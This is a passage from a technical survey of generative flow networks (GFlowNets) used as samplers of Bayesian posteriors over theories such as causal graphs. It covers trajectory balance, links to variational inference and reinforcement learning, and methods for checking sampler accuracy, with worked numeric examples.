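Z q(τ) = R(τ)

The network learns Z as a by-product of learning to sample, so nobody needs to know it in advance. The probabilities q(τ) add up to one, so summing the equation over all theories gives Z = Σ R(τ), which is the normalising constant P(D). Dividing by Z then shows that q(τ) is the posterior. In the running example, the rewards are 0.0360, 0.0036 and 0.0004, so the only solution is Z = 0.040 with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

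An untrained network satisfies none of these equations, so training minimises a loss that measures how much the two sides of each equation differ. Jain and colleagues give two versions, the squared difference between the two sides and the squared difference between their logarithms. The choice matters for rare theories such as C. If Z is correct but the network gives C half the probability it should, the logarithmic loss is 0.48, the same as if it had halved A's probability. Without logarithms, the loss would be 8,100 times smaller for C than for A, so training would hardly correct the error in C. Most current methods use the logarithmic version.

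### Building a theory in steps

There are 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs on ten variables, too many for a network to list a probability for each, so a GFlowNet starts with no arrows and adds them one at a time. At each step, it takes the unfinished graph as input and assigns a probability to stopping and to each arrow it could add without creating a loop. It never has more than 91 options (90 possible arrows, plus stopping), and it finishes after adding at most 45 arrows.

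An unfinished theory is a state s, and construction starts from the empty state s₀. The forward policy P_F(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′. A path is a sequence of moves from s₀ to a finished theory, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Every move must add something to the theory, so no path can return to an earlier state.

The three-theory example needs only two choices. The network first chooses A (probability 0.9) or "not A" (0.1), and after "not A" it chooses B (0.9) or C (0.1). Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives A, B and C their correct probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01.

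*Trajectory balance* (2022) compares such a network to water running through pipes. All the water enters at the start, divides at every choice, and leaves at the finished theories. The amount leaving at each theory must equal that theory's reward.

| Move | Flow | Share of the flow at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Start → A | 0.0360 | 0.9 |
| Start → not A | 0.0040 | 0.1 |
| Not A → B | 0.0036 | 0.9 |
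| Not A → C | 0.0004 | 0.1 |

The shares are the forward policy. The oldest training method, from 2021, has the network output the flow F(s→s′) for every move and enforces the flow-matching condition, under which as much flows into each intermediate state as out of it:

Σ F(s→s′) over all s that lead to s′ = Σ F(s′→s″) over all s″ that follow s′

At "not A", the inflow of 0.0040 equals the outflow of 0.0036 + 0.0004. For a finished theory, the inflow must equal the reward. If all these equations hold, choosing each step with probability equal to its share of the outflow produces theories in proportion to their rewards.

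Flow matching has to list every state that could have led to the current one, which is slow when there are many. The detailed balance condition avoids the list by adding a backward policy, P_B(s|s′), the probability that a path now at s′ came from s:

F(s) P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) P_B(s|s′)

Here F(s) is the total flow through s. For the move from the start to "not A", the condition is 0.040 × 0.1 = 0.0040 × 1. The backward probability is 1 because the example is a tree, in which only one path leads to each state. But in a causal graph with k arrows, any of them could have been added last, and a simple backward policy gives each a probability of 1/k.

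Both conditions are local, and *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains why this makes learning slow. A surprising reward at the end of a path at first corrects only the last move. Later visits correct the earlier moves one at a time, back to the start. A graph with forty arrows can need many visits before its reward affects the choice of the first arrow.

### Trajectory balance, and why zero loss is enough

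Trajectory balance applies one condition to a whole path. For a path s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ that ends in theory τ, it requires

Z × P_F(s₁|s₀) × … × P_F(sₙ|sₙ₋₁) = R(τ) × P_B(s₀|s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁|sₙ)

The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Z is a single trainable number, and the network no longer has to estimate the flow through each state.

Whitammer and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero on every complete path, the network samples each theory in proportion to its reward. The argument takes two sums. First fix a theory τ and add up the condition over all the paths that end in it. On the left, the path probabilities add up to q(τ), the total probability that the network produces τ. On the right, the backward products add up to 1, because they are the probabilities of all the ways in which τ could have come about. This leaves

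Z q(τ) = R(τ)

which is the equation for a network that lists every theory. Adding it up over all theories again gives Z = Σ R(τ), so q(τ) is the posterior.

The proof requires positive rewards. In practice, the network must also be flexible enough to satisfy the condition, and training must visit every path with some probability. The proof holds for any backward policy P_B, and exactly one forward policy P_F balances each choice. Some researchers therefore fix P_B so that all possible last moves are equally likely, while others train it together with P_F. On a grid of 64 × 64 cells, Whitammer and colleagues found that training P_B made convergence much faster, perhaps because training could reach any of many correct solutions.

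In the running example, suppose both choices start at fifty-fifty, so A has probability 0.5 and B and C have 0.25 each. The loss is quadratic in log Z, so log Z moves towards the value that balances the paths on average, which gives Z ≈ 0.0186. The left side of the condition is then about a quarter of what it should be for A, 1.3 times what it should be for B and nearly 12 times what it should be for C. Further training raises the probability of A and lowers that of C, and Z rises to 0.040 as the probabilities approach the posterior. Whitammer and colleagues found it helpful to train Z at a higher learning rate than the rest of the network.

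Experiments on several tasks compared trajectory balance with the local conditions. In one, the network built molecules in up to eight steps, choosing from about 10¹⁶ possibilities, and trajectory balance ran up to five times faster than flow matching. In another, the network wrote 120-bit strings, which earned high rewards near any of 60 hidden targets. Flow matching did better when each step added more bits, making the paths shorter, while trajectory balance did well at any path length. In designing short proteins that kill microbes, trajectory balance also produced a top hundred with a higher average reward and more variety (an average of 18 edits apart, against 13).

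Trajectory balance produces noisy updates because its loss depends on every random choice along a path. A compromise called sub-trajectory balance applies the condition to segments of paths. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) uses segments to learn an evaluation function for methods that improve the policy directly.

### Training on theories from other sources

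The simplest way to collect paths for training is to let the network generate them, which is called on-policy training. This method can miss a theory even when the average loss is close to zero. Suppose the network in the example chooses A with a probability of 0.909, and after "not A" it chooses C only once in a million times. If Z is 0.0396, the condition holds almost exactly for A and B. The loss on the path to C is about 135, but the network generates that path only once in 11 million attempts, so the average loss is about 0.00001 and training appears to have succeeded. Z is only 1% too low.

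Off-policy training draws paths from a distribution other than the sampler's own. If each choice in the example were uniformly random 10% of the time during training, about one path in 150 would reach C. The average loss would be 0.89, and training would quickly correct the error. The random choices do not bias the final sampler, because they change only how often training uses each equation, not the equations or their solution.

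Training paths can come from many sources. Researchers often sample them from a flattened version of the network's own probabilities, or reuse stored paths from earlier in training. They can also start from a finished theory and use the backward policy to take it apart, which gives a path that could have built it. A scientist who thinks C might be true could add it to the training this way, even if the network would never have proposed it, and C would still get only the probability that its reward warrants.

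Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, measured the benefit of off-policy training on causal graphs with up to five variables, where they could compute the posterior exactly. With five variables, off-policy trajectory balance came about 500 times closer to the posterior than the on-policy version, by a standard measure of distance between distributions.

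How best to explore is still an open problem. Random choices work well in a tree with two decisions, but they rarely find one particular combination on a path of forty moves. According to *Particle GFlowNets* (2026), recent exploration methods need less training data, but many take a lot of computation because they run the network many times for each sample.

### Variational inference

Variational inference also turns sampling into optimisation, and it is the older method. It searches a family of distributions for the member q that is closest to the posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has two directions:

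Reverse: Σ q(τ) log [q(τ)/p(τ)]

Forward: Σ p(τ) log [p(τ)/q(τ)]

The reverse divergence is an average over the theories that the sampler produces, so theories that it leaves out hardly affect the result. A sampler that never produced C but was otherwise correct would have a reverse divergence of only 0.01, and one that left out half the posterior would have a reverse divergence of only 0.69. The forward divergence is an average over the posterior, and it becomes infinite if the sampler gives any plausible theory a probability of zero. Minimising the reverse divergence therefore tends to make the sampler drop theories. Minimising the forward divergence tends to make it keep them, though it sometimes spreads probability over poor theories as well.

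Most variational methods use the reverse divergence because they can estimate it from the sampler's own output. Estimating the forward divergence requires either draws from the posterior or importance weights to replace them.

GFlowNets trained on their own paths are closely related to reverse variational inference. For one path, the gradient of the trajectory balance loss is

2 × (log Z + log P_F − log R − log P_B) × ∇ log P_F

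where P_F and P_B stand for the products along the path. The probabilities of all paths always add up to one, so ∇ log P_F averages to zero over the network's own paths, and the constant log Z drops out of the average. What remains is twice the gradient of the reverse divergence between the forward and backward distributions over paths. Whitammer and colleagues prove this, and they note that Z still helps by reducing the noise. Z also carries information about the divergence. In the fifty-fifty example, the learned Z of 0.0186 was below the true 0.040, and the logarithm of the ratio between them, 0.77, is exactly the reverse divergence of that untrained sampler.

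Jain and colleagues say GFlowNets fix variational inference's tendency to drop theories. The equivalence suggests that the fix comes mostly from exploration, since without exploration, trajectory balance pushes the network in the same average direction as the reverse divergence. The advantage of a GFlowNet is that it can learn from any path without importance weights. In Whitammer and colleagues' experiments on molecules, a variational method trained off-policy with the necessary weights did worse than it did on-policy, while trajectory balance did better off-policy.

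Later work made the choice of divergence more flexible. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) studied how to train GFlowNets directly on several divergences and when this works. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, went further with a family of losses that remain valid for paths from any source. Write Δ for the difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the trajectory balance condition. The standard loss, up to a constant factor, is Δ²/2. The loss that corresponds to the forward divergence is

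e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1

The standard loss penalizes too much and too little probability equally, while the forward version penalizes too little far more heavily. For the sampler that almost never produces C, Δ is about −11.6 on the path to C, which gives a standard loss of 67 and a forward loss of about 111,000. If Δ were +11.6, the forward loss would be 10.6.

Fawkes and Hartford tried several losses from this family on a grid with high rewards near its four corners. Samplers trained with the forward loss found all four corners faster than those trained with standard trajectory balance. Samplers trained with a loss of the opposite emphasis stayed at the first corner they found. When Fawkes and Hartford trained a network to design molecules, they had to use milder versions of the losses to keep training stable. A loss weighted slightly towards the forward divergence gave more diverse molecules than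 trajectory balance, while one weighted the other way led the network to produce only a few different molecules. The best results came from starting with the forward-weighted loss and gradually changing to the other.

Training still requires exploration, whichever loss is used. If the network in the example trained only on paths it sampled itself, it would encounter the loss of 111,000 only once in 11 million attempts.

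### Learning from simulated data

Neural posterior estimation is another way to minimise the forward divergence. It uses simulated data, for which the true theory is known. It repeatedly draws a theory from the prior, uses it to generate a data set, and trains a network to assign that theory a high probability given that data set.

Of 100,000 simulations, about 50,000 would use theory A, 40,000 theory B and 10,000 theory C. The likelihoods in the running example are 0.072, 0.009 and 0.004, so the data D would come up about 3,600 times under A, 360 times under B and 40 times under C. The theories' shares of these 4,000 simulations are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, which are their posterior probabilities. A network that learns to predict the theory from the data therefore learns the posterior, and training it doesn't require computing a likelihood or a normalising constant.

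This is useful because many scientific theories are simulators. As Jain and colleagues point out, a simulator can often generate outcomes even when nobody can compute the probability it assigns to a given outcome. A GFlowNet needs that probability, or an estimate of it, to calculate the reward.

But simulation from the prior wastes effort on data that never occurred. In this example, 4% of the simulations produced the actual data. A realistic data set would almost never come up exactly, so the network would have to generalise from similar ones. If the real data look unlike anything in the simulations, there is little reason to trust its answer. Simulation also rarely produces theories with a low prior. Under the prior over programs from the first section, a particular 100-bit program would come up roughly once in 10³⁰ simulations, even if it explained the real data perfectly. A GFlowNet at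 least has a chance of finding such a program, because it can concentrate on theories that score well on the real data.

### Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

Building a theory in steps and receiving a reward at the end looks like reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, though, and a sampler trained that way would always choose A. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness. If each theory pays the logarithm of R(τ), and the bonus is the entropy of q (a measure of how spread out its choices are), then in a tree the objective is

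Σ q(τ) log R(τ) − Σ q(τ) log q(τ)

This equals log P(D) minus the reverse divergence between q and the posterior. Its maximum is therefore log P(D), the logarithm of the normalising constant, reached when q is the posterior. In the example, always choosing A scores −3.32, while sampling from the posterior scores log 0.040 = −3.22. In a tree, then, this kind of reinforcement learning has the same goal as reverse variational inference.

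The equivalence fails when several paths lead to the same theory. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri et al., 2024) illustrates this with three molecules, one of which the network can build in two ways. The optimal policy gives each path a probability proportional to the reward, so that molecule appears twice as often as it should relative to the other two. The bias is much larger for causal graphs. The network can add the arrows of a ten-arrow graph in 3,628,800 different orders, so the graph would appear that many times as often as a one-arrow graph with the same reward.

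The solution is to divide the reward among the paths. Tiapkin and Naumov (2023) showed in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* that GFlowNet training in general is a reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward. The modification adds log P_B, where P_B is the backward policy, to the reward for each move. If P_B treats all possible last moves as equally likely, each of the 3,628,800 paths gets an equal share of the ten-arrow graph's reward, and the shares add up to the correct total. Deleu and colleagues extended this correction to rewards that arrive during construction as well as at the end.

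They also proved that several training methods from the two fields are equivalent once the reward includes the correction. Sub-trajectory balance matches path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning method from 2017, and a version of detailed balance for causal graphs matches a variant of soft Q-learning. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) proves another equivalence. Relative trajectory balance takes a network already trained to sample from the prior and trains it to sample from the prior times a reward, such as the likelihood. Its loss equals that of Trust-PCL, a reinforcement learning method from 2018, up to a constant factor.

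These results make it hard to argue that GFlowNets are a fundamentally different kind of algorithm. Tiapkin and Naumov found that standard entropy-regularised methods can compete with GFlowNet training, contrary to earlier reports. In practice, the methods differ in how they correct for multiple paths, where their training paths come from and how noisy their updates are.

### One data set or many

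In the simpler of two kinds of amortised inference, a network learns the posterior for one fixed data set. Whitammer and colleagues tested samplers of this kind for small causal graphs, using 100 observations for each sampler. Training is worthwhile if people want many draws for the same data. But when new data arrive, every likelihood changes and the network needs more training.

In the more ambitious case, the network takes the data set as an input and learns q(τ|D) for many data sets at once. Neural posterior estimation works this way by design. A GFlowNet can do it too, but every data set has its own normalising constant, so a single trainable Z is no longer enough. A second network can learn Z as a function of D. Fawkes and Hartford describe another option, drawing a batch of theories for the same data set and estimating log Z from them. For the standard loss, the estimate is the average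 of log R(τ) − log q(τ) over the batch, at least when each theory has only one path. This avoids training a second network, but until the sampler is accurate, the estimate is too low on average, as it was in the fifty-fifty example.

A network trained on many data sets can quickly sample theories for new ones, but it has more to learn, and its accuracy on any one data set depends on how well it generalises. Further training on the data set of interest could combine the two approaches.

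Large data sets also make each reward slow to compute, because the likelihood has a factor for every observation. Jain and colleagues note that the logarithmic loss allows a faster estimate. For independent observations, the log-likelihood is a sum, so one can add the terms for a few randomly chosen observations and scale up the result. This estimate is right on average, which is enough for the squared loss to lead to the correct sampler, but it can be very noisy.

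### Larger problems and losses above zero

*Particle GFlowNets* calls GFlowNets "notoriously difficult to train" and considers this the main obstacle to wider use. *Partial GFlowNet* (2026) tackles very large collections by dividing them into regions. A planner restricts the network's search to one region at a time, checks the quality of what the network finds there, and decides when and where to move next. The loss still takes every possible move into account, so the network learns the condition for the whole collection.

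A network on a problem of realistic size will never reach a loss of exactly zero, and the original proof does not cover losses that are merely small. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, closed much of this gap. For trajectory balance, their bound is

forward divergence + reverse divergence ≤ c √(K M)

M is the average of the loss term (log left side − log right side)² during training. The number c measures how much the forward and backward distributions over paths differ, and is at most 2. K measures coverage. Each path has a ratio, which is its share of that difference divided by how often training visits it, and K is the largest of these ratios. K is very large if training rarely visits a path on which the sampler is badly wrong.

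The sampler that almost never produces C shows how the factors interact. Its true total divergence is about 0.12, and the bound is 0.16 whether it trains on-policy or with 10% random choices. With random choices, M is 0.89 and K is about 76, so the error shows up as a large loss. On-policy, the same sampler has an M of only 0.00001 and a K of about 5.5 million, so the loss alone would barely show the error.

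Hu and colleagues also bound how fast training converges. Under their assumptions, the expected divergence after T steps is at most on the order of ε + 1/√T, where ε reflects errors that training cannot correct because of the network's design. Halving the 1/√T term takes four times as many steps. The assumptions include good coverage and limited changes in the source of the training paths, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these need checking for real neural networks. Coverage is especially hard to check, since calculating K requires the posterior that the network is meant to learn.

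## How closely trained samplers match the true posterior

When a problem is small enough, researchers can score every theory, compute the exact posterior and compare a trained sampler with it. The best samplers match the posterior very closely in these tests. But this comparison becomes infeasible above roughly ten billion theories, and the checks that work on larger problems can miss a theory that the sampler never produces.

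### Causal graphs with five variables

One of the first such tests used DAG-GFlowNet, a sampler of causal graphs. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) generated a random network of five variables with linear effects and Gaussian noise, and drew 100 observations from it. They scored all 29,281 possible graphs against these observations to get the exact posterior, and trained DAG-GFlowNet on the same scores. They repeated the test with 20 different networks.

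For each pair of variables, they compared the sampler's probability of an arrow from one to the other with the exact value, and did the same for directed paths of any length. Both kinds of probability correlated strongly with the exact ones. The result for paths is useful for judging risk because the exact shortcut from the first section generally cannot handle long chains of causes.

In a 2024 thesis, Deleu compared the sampler's whole distribution with the posterior using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap.

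| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-GFlowNet (detailed balance) | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse divergence, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

A divergence of 0.0005 is small but still allows errors that matter to a guardrail. In the worst case, the sampler could miss theories that together hold about 0.14% of the posterior. It could also get the probability of some event wrong by about 0.03, which is more than the risk of 0.0117 in the running example. The divergence also grows quickly with the number of variables, so good results at five variables do not guarantee good results at twenty. From three variables to five, it rose about 90-fold for DAG-GFlowNet and 1,500-fold for off-policy trajectory balance,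 while the number of graphs rose 1,200-fold.

### Larger graphs and real cells

For twenty variables there are about 10⁷² graphs, so nobody can compute the full posterior by listing them. Deleu, Góis and colleagues instead measured how close the sampled graphs were to the graph that generated the data. They compared DAG-GFlowNet with two MCMC methods, two variational methods and two bootstrap methods, which resample the data many times and find one good graph for each resampled set. DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with all of them on 25 data sets. At fifty variables it was still competitive, but its results varied more, and the researchers thought the network was partly underfitting.

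Deleu's thesis criticises this kind of comparison. A method that always returned the true graph would get a perfect score but approximate the posterior terribly, since 100 observations are too few to identify a single graph. The score also favours graphs with few arrows. The true graphs had about 40 arrows on average, so a method that always returned an empty graph would be about 40 changes from the truth, which is a respectable result.

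Data on eleven proteins in human immune cells allow an indirect comparison between DAG-GFlowNet and the exact posterior. Each method's score is the chance that it gives an arrow in an accepted reference graph a higher probability than an arrow outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. On 853 cells measured under a single condition, DAG-GFlowNet and six other methods all scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Adding experiments in which biologists had altered particular proteins gave 5,400 cells. On this larger set, exact arrow probabilities that earlier researchers had computed by dynamic programming scored 0.816, DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700, and an MCMC method scored 0.665. DAG-GFlowNet recovered a little under two thirds of the exact posterior's advantage over guessing, on a problem with about 3.2 × 10²² possible graphs. The reference graph may be wrong, however, because cells contain feedback loops that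 an acyclic graph cannot represent.

More data can make training harder. Suppose one graph fits each observation better than another by 0.1 in log-likelihood. It is then about 22,000 times as probable after 100 observations and about 10²³⁴ times as probable after 5,400. The network has to reproduce such ratios from one arrow to the next. Shrinking the log scores would make training easier but change the target. Halving them in the running example would raise C's probability from 0.01 to 0.07.

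### Graphs together with their parameters

DAG-GFlowNet requires an exact average over the strengths of the causes in each graph, which only a few families of theories allow. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) removed this requirement with JSP-GFN, a sampler that draws both a graph and its strengths. After the graph is finished, the network outputs a normal distribution, and the strengths are drawn from it. The observations are independent once the strengths are fixed, so training can use small batches of data.

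Deleu reports a test on 20 data sets with five variables, which also compares the estimates with the exact posterior. The error below is the root-mean-square difference between estimated and exact arrow probabilities.

| Method | Error | Correlation with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| Bootstrap with GES | 0.263 | 0.635 |
| Bootstrap with PC | 0.305 | 0.570 |
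| DiBS (variational) | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| MCMC, two versions | 0.357 | 0.07 and 0.03 |

JSP-GFN also drew strengths that were far more probable under the exact posterior than those drawn by any other method. *A theory of continuous generative flow networks* (2023) had used this measure earlier.

The table probably makes MCMC look worse than it is. A long enough walk over five-variable graphs would converge, so correlations near zero suggest that these walks had not converged. The walks had to change graphs and strengths together, and a new arrow with a badly chosen strength fits the data poorly. The problem also suited JSP-GFN, because the exact posterior over strengths was itself a normal distribution.

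Deleu extended the test to networks with twenty variables, including some in which small neural networks with 2,220 parameters determined the effects. This time, Deleu measured how well each method predicted 100 new observations. JSP-GFN gave the best predictions for the networks with linear effects.

### Evolutionary trees, sets and a line of 256 points

Evolutionary trees raise the same counting problem as causal graphs. There are 34,459,425 possible rooted trees for ten species. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) used small tree problems, along with sets, sequences and grids, to study how errors spread through a sampler, and measured accuracy by total variation distance.

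They found that an error early in construction can do more damage than one near the end. Suppose that a network with a total flow of F sends an extra flow δ into one state. Then

δ/(F+δ) × (1 − m) ≤ total variation ≤ δ/(F+δ) × (1 − p)

where m is the posterior probability of all theories reachable from that state, and p is that of the least probable one. In the running example, F is 0.040. Sending an extra 0.004 into "not A" gives a distance of 0.082 if B and C share the extra flow in the correct proportions, and 0.090 if all of it goes to C. In the second case, C's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10, and the estimated risk rises from 0.0117 to about 0.092.

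da Silva and colleagues therefore changed the detailed balance loss to give more weight to moves with fewer finished objects beyond them. The extra weight on late moves keeps the early ones from dominating the loss. Training converged faster on evolutionary trees and sets, and about as fast as before on sequences and grids.

Samplers can have trouble even with very small collections. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, 2026) describes a sampler trained on a distribution over 256 points in a line, with one peak near each end. The sampler starts at point 1 and decides at every point whether to stop or move on. An untrained network that stopped half the time would reach the far peak about once in 10⁷⁶ attempts.

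To solve this, they divided the line into thirds and gave the network the number of the chosen third as an additional input. At each step, the program blocks any move that would make it impossible to finish in that third. The ordinary sampler needed more than three times as many training steps to reach comparable accuracy. The modified method depends on simple groupings, such as grouping graphs by their number of arrows. For arbitrary groupings, deciding whether an unfinished object can still end up in the right group is NP-complete.

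In another problem from the same paper, the sampler chooses among the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets of 64 items. The results can be partly checked because each subset's score is a product of one number per item, so a simple formula gives how often each item should appear. The grouped sampler matched these frequencies in less than half the usual number of training steps. Matching them does not guarantee a correct distribution, however. If every item should appear half the time, a sampler that alternated between the empty set and the full set would match the frequencies exactly.

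da Silva, Souza and Lahlou also tested causal graphs that allow for hidden common causes. Grouping improved exploration and speed, but they could measure the accuracy of the full distribution only for tiny graphs. For larger ones, they substituted an artificial distribution with known arrow probabilities.

### Distributions that a sampler cannot learn

Some samplers cannot match their target however long they are trained. Many GFlowNets, for example, use graph neural networks, which represent each node of a graph by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. If two possible additions to the graph end up with the same representation, the network must give them equal probabilities, even when they lead to different graphs with different scores.

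da Silva and colleagues proved that this makes some targets unreachable, and constructed examples with eight points, each connected to three others. Adding one connection could produce a graph with a score of 0.1 or a different graph with a score of 0.9. The network chose each half the time, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. When they also gave the network a description of the graph that each addition would produce, it learned the correct probabilities.

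The limitation does not apply to every graph problem. The same paper proves that graph neural networks can represent any distribution over trees if they build each tree one edge at a time. In a causal graph, the variables have names, and a network given those names as inputs can distinguish edges that would otherwise look alike. Da Silva, Souza and Lahlou also proved that a sampler given random numbers as extra inputs can approximate any distribution over graphs built by adding edges.

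A network that can represent the posterior must still learn it. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the trajectory balance objective bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, so reducing the loss brings the sampler closer. Under the bound from the previous section, however, a small measured loss is informative only if training covered the paths where the sampler is wrong.

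Hu and colleagues describe another 2026 result, by Lei and others, that gives a guarantee when the balance error is small on every path. This condition would rule out missed theories. If the two sides of the trajectory balance equation never differed by more than a factor of 1.1, no theory's probability could be wrong by more than a factor of 1.21. But nobody can check every path in a large problem, so a sampler's accuracy depends on how well it generalises from the paths it trained on.

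*Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* gives the first bounds on this generalisation that depend on the training data, and shows that larger collections make it worse. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Bengio (2025) ran experiments on graphs and found that the functions GFlowNets learn have regularities that help them generalise. They were surprised to find that GFlowNets are also sensitive to off-policy training, so the large benefit of off-policy training for small causal graphs may not carry over to other problems or other sources of training paths.

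### Checking a sampler when the posterior is unknown

One check compares how often a sampler produces a theory with the theory's score. The probabilities q(τ) of a correct sampler satisfy the equation from the previous section, which in logarithms is

log q(τ) = log R(τ) − log P(D)

The last term is the same for every theory, so a plot of log q against log R should be a straight line with a slope of 1.

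Computing q(τ) is difficult because a graph with 40 arrows can be built in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ different orders. Deleu estimated it by searching for the most probable orders and sampling from the rest. For 1,000 graphs that DAG-GFlowNet produced on a twenty-variable problem, the slope was relatively close to 1.

This check cannot detect a missed theory if all the theories in the plot come from the sampler. Suppose a sampler never produced C but was otherwise correct. It would produce A ten times as often as B, which is also the ratio of their scores, so the slope would be exactly 1. Deleu acknowledges this bias. The line-fitting method in the test also ignores outliers, so the slope could look right even if some graphs had badly wrong probabilities. Adding C to the plot would reveal the problem, but only if someone had already found C.

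da Silva and colleagues proposed a check called flow consistency in subgraphs, or FCS. It draws a small subset of theories, rescales the sampler's probabilities and the scores so that each add up to one within the subset, and computes the total variation distance between them. The result is the average over many subsets. Rescaling removes the unknown normalising constant.

For the sampler that never produces C, the distance is 0 on the subset {A, B}, 0.011 on {A, C} and 0.1 on {B, C}. If every subset has some chance of selection, FCS is zero only for a correct sampler. But in practice, the subsets come from batches of paths that some policy generates. If that policy almost never reaches C, FCS misses the sampler's failure to produce C, as the slope does.

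On problems where da Silva and colleagues could compute the true distance, its rank correlation with FCS was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences. FCS was up to a thousand times faster to compute. The high correlation shows that FCS ranks samplers well, but not that a sampler with a low FCS has a low risk of missing part of the posterior. Their bound on the true distance includes a multiplier proportional to the number of theories divided by the subset size. For 10¹⁰ theories and subsets of 100, the multiplier is 50 million, so the bound is useful only if the sampler is extremely accurate on every subset.

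They also found that popular measures of progress can be misleading. Researchers often count the high-scoring objects a sampler finds, or average the scores of the best ones. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) used another measure, which divides the average score of the samples by the average score under the correct distribution and caps the result at 100%. In the running example, a sampler that always produced A would get 100% on this measure, because A has the highest score.

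In experiments by Da Silva and colleagues, two GFlowNet variants that provably learn the wrong distribution scored 100% on every task they were tried on. Samplers trained with ordinary trajectory balance were much closer to the correct distribution but scored between 81% and 97%. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that some experiments in the original papers on these variants used the incorrect version.

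To check calibration, a tester simulates many data sets from theories drawn from the prior, as in neural posterior estimation, and records the probabilities the sampler assigns for each data set. When the sampler gives a theory a probability of 1%, that theory should be true about 1% of the time. This check takes little compute for a network that takes the data as input, but a sampler for one fixed data set would have to be retrained for every simulation.

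A sampler can be well calibrated without having learned from the data. One that always returned the prior (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1) would pass a calibration check, because A is true in half the simulations. Calibration checks can also miss rare failures. Theory C generates the running example's data in only 40 of 100,000 simulations, so a check with 1,000 simulations would include, on average, fewer than one case in which missing C matters.

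Deleu considers performance on a practical task, such as predicting new data, probably the most reliable test. It doesn't require the true posterior, and it measures what most users want from a sampler. But leaving out C would change the predicted probability of any single outcome by at most 0.01. That change could easily go unnoticed in an average over ordinary data, even though leaving out C would lower the estimated risk of the action from 0.0117 to 0.0027.

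### The distance to theories in language or code

In *Streaming, Distributed, and Asynchronous Amortized Inference*, da Silva Henrique and Mesquita put the limit for direct comparison at about 10¹⁰ objects. That allows causal graphs with up to seven variables, or programs of up to 33 bits, about four characters of text. They also say that most advances in GFlowNets have been on relatively small problems. Da Silva and colleagues did not include language in their tests.

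Graphs and programs differ in more than size. Every unfinished graph in DAG-GFlowNet is also a complete theory with its own score, so training gets information at every step. Adding an arrow changes the score of only one variable, so the new score is quick to compute. An unfinished program usually has no likelihood, and changing one character can alter everything the finished program predicts. Many differently written programs also make identical predictions, so a check that compares individual programs could be wrong about the total probability of the theory they express. Similar problems arise for sentences in experiments with language models.

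Large data sets also make scoring slow. *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets* (da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) speeds up training by dividing the data among several computers, training a sampler on each part, and then training a final sampler on the product of their distributions. In standard benchmarks, this halved the training time with no loss of accuracy. But multiplying the distributions can pass one sampler's mistakes on to the final sampler. If any of these samplers gives C a probability of zero, so does the product, however well C explains the rest of the data.

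## Networks that answer directly and explanations that support them

Even with a learned sampler, answering each question can take many samples. In the running example, estimating a risk of 0.0117 to within a tenth of its value takes about 5,800 sampled theories, and a guardrail might have to check thousands of actions a day. Bengio suggested in 2023 that the sampled theories could instead be used to train a second network to output the average directly. The most successful networks of this kind predict entries in tables of data. For questions in ordinary language, some researchers sample only the parts of an explanation that the question depends on, instead of whole theories.

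### Why squared error gives the average

To make one training example, we pick a question x, draw a theory τ from the posterior, and record the probability P(y|x,τ) that this theory gives to the outcome. The network outputs a number a, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. For a single question, the expected loss is

Σ P(τ|D) (a − P(y|x,τ))² = (a − P(y|x,D))² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the theories' predictions. The network has no influence over σ², so the loss is lowest when a equals the posterior predictive. In the running example, the target is 0.001 in 90% of draws, 0.02 in 9% and 0.9 in 1%. No target is ever 0.0117, but that is the output with the lowest expected loss. The choice of loss matters here. The absolute difference would be lowest at the median of the targets, which is 0.001, theory A's answer.

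Jain and colleagues present this method as an alternative to averaging fresh draws for every new question. If the network is large enough and trains long enough, it converges to the average, and each answer then takes one pass. They expect the biggest gain from generalisation. When many questions share structure, the network can combine what it learns from one or two draws on each. Otherwise there is no such gain, because the network would need about 5,800 draws per question during training instead of afterwards.

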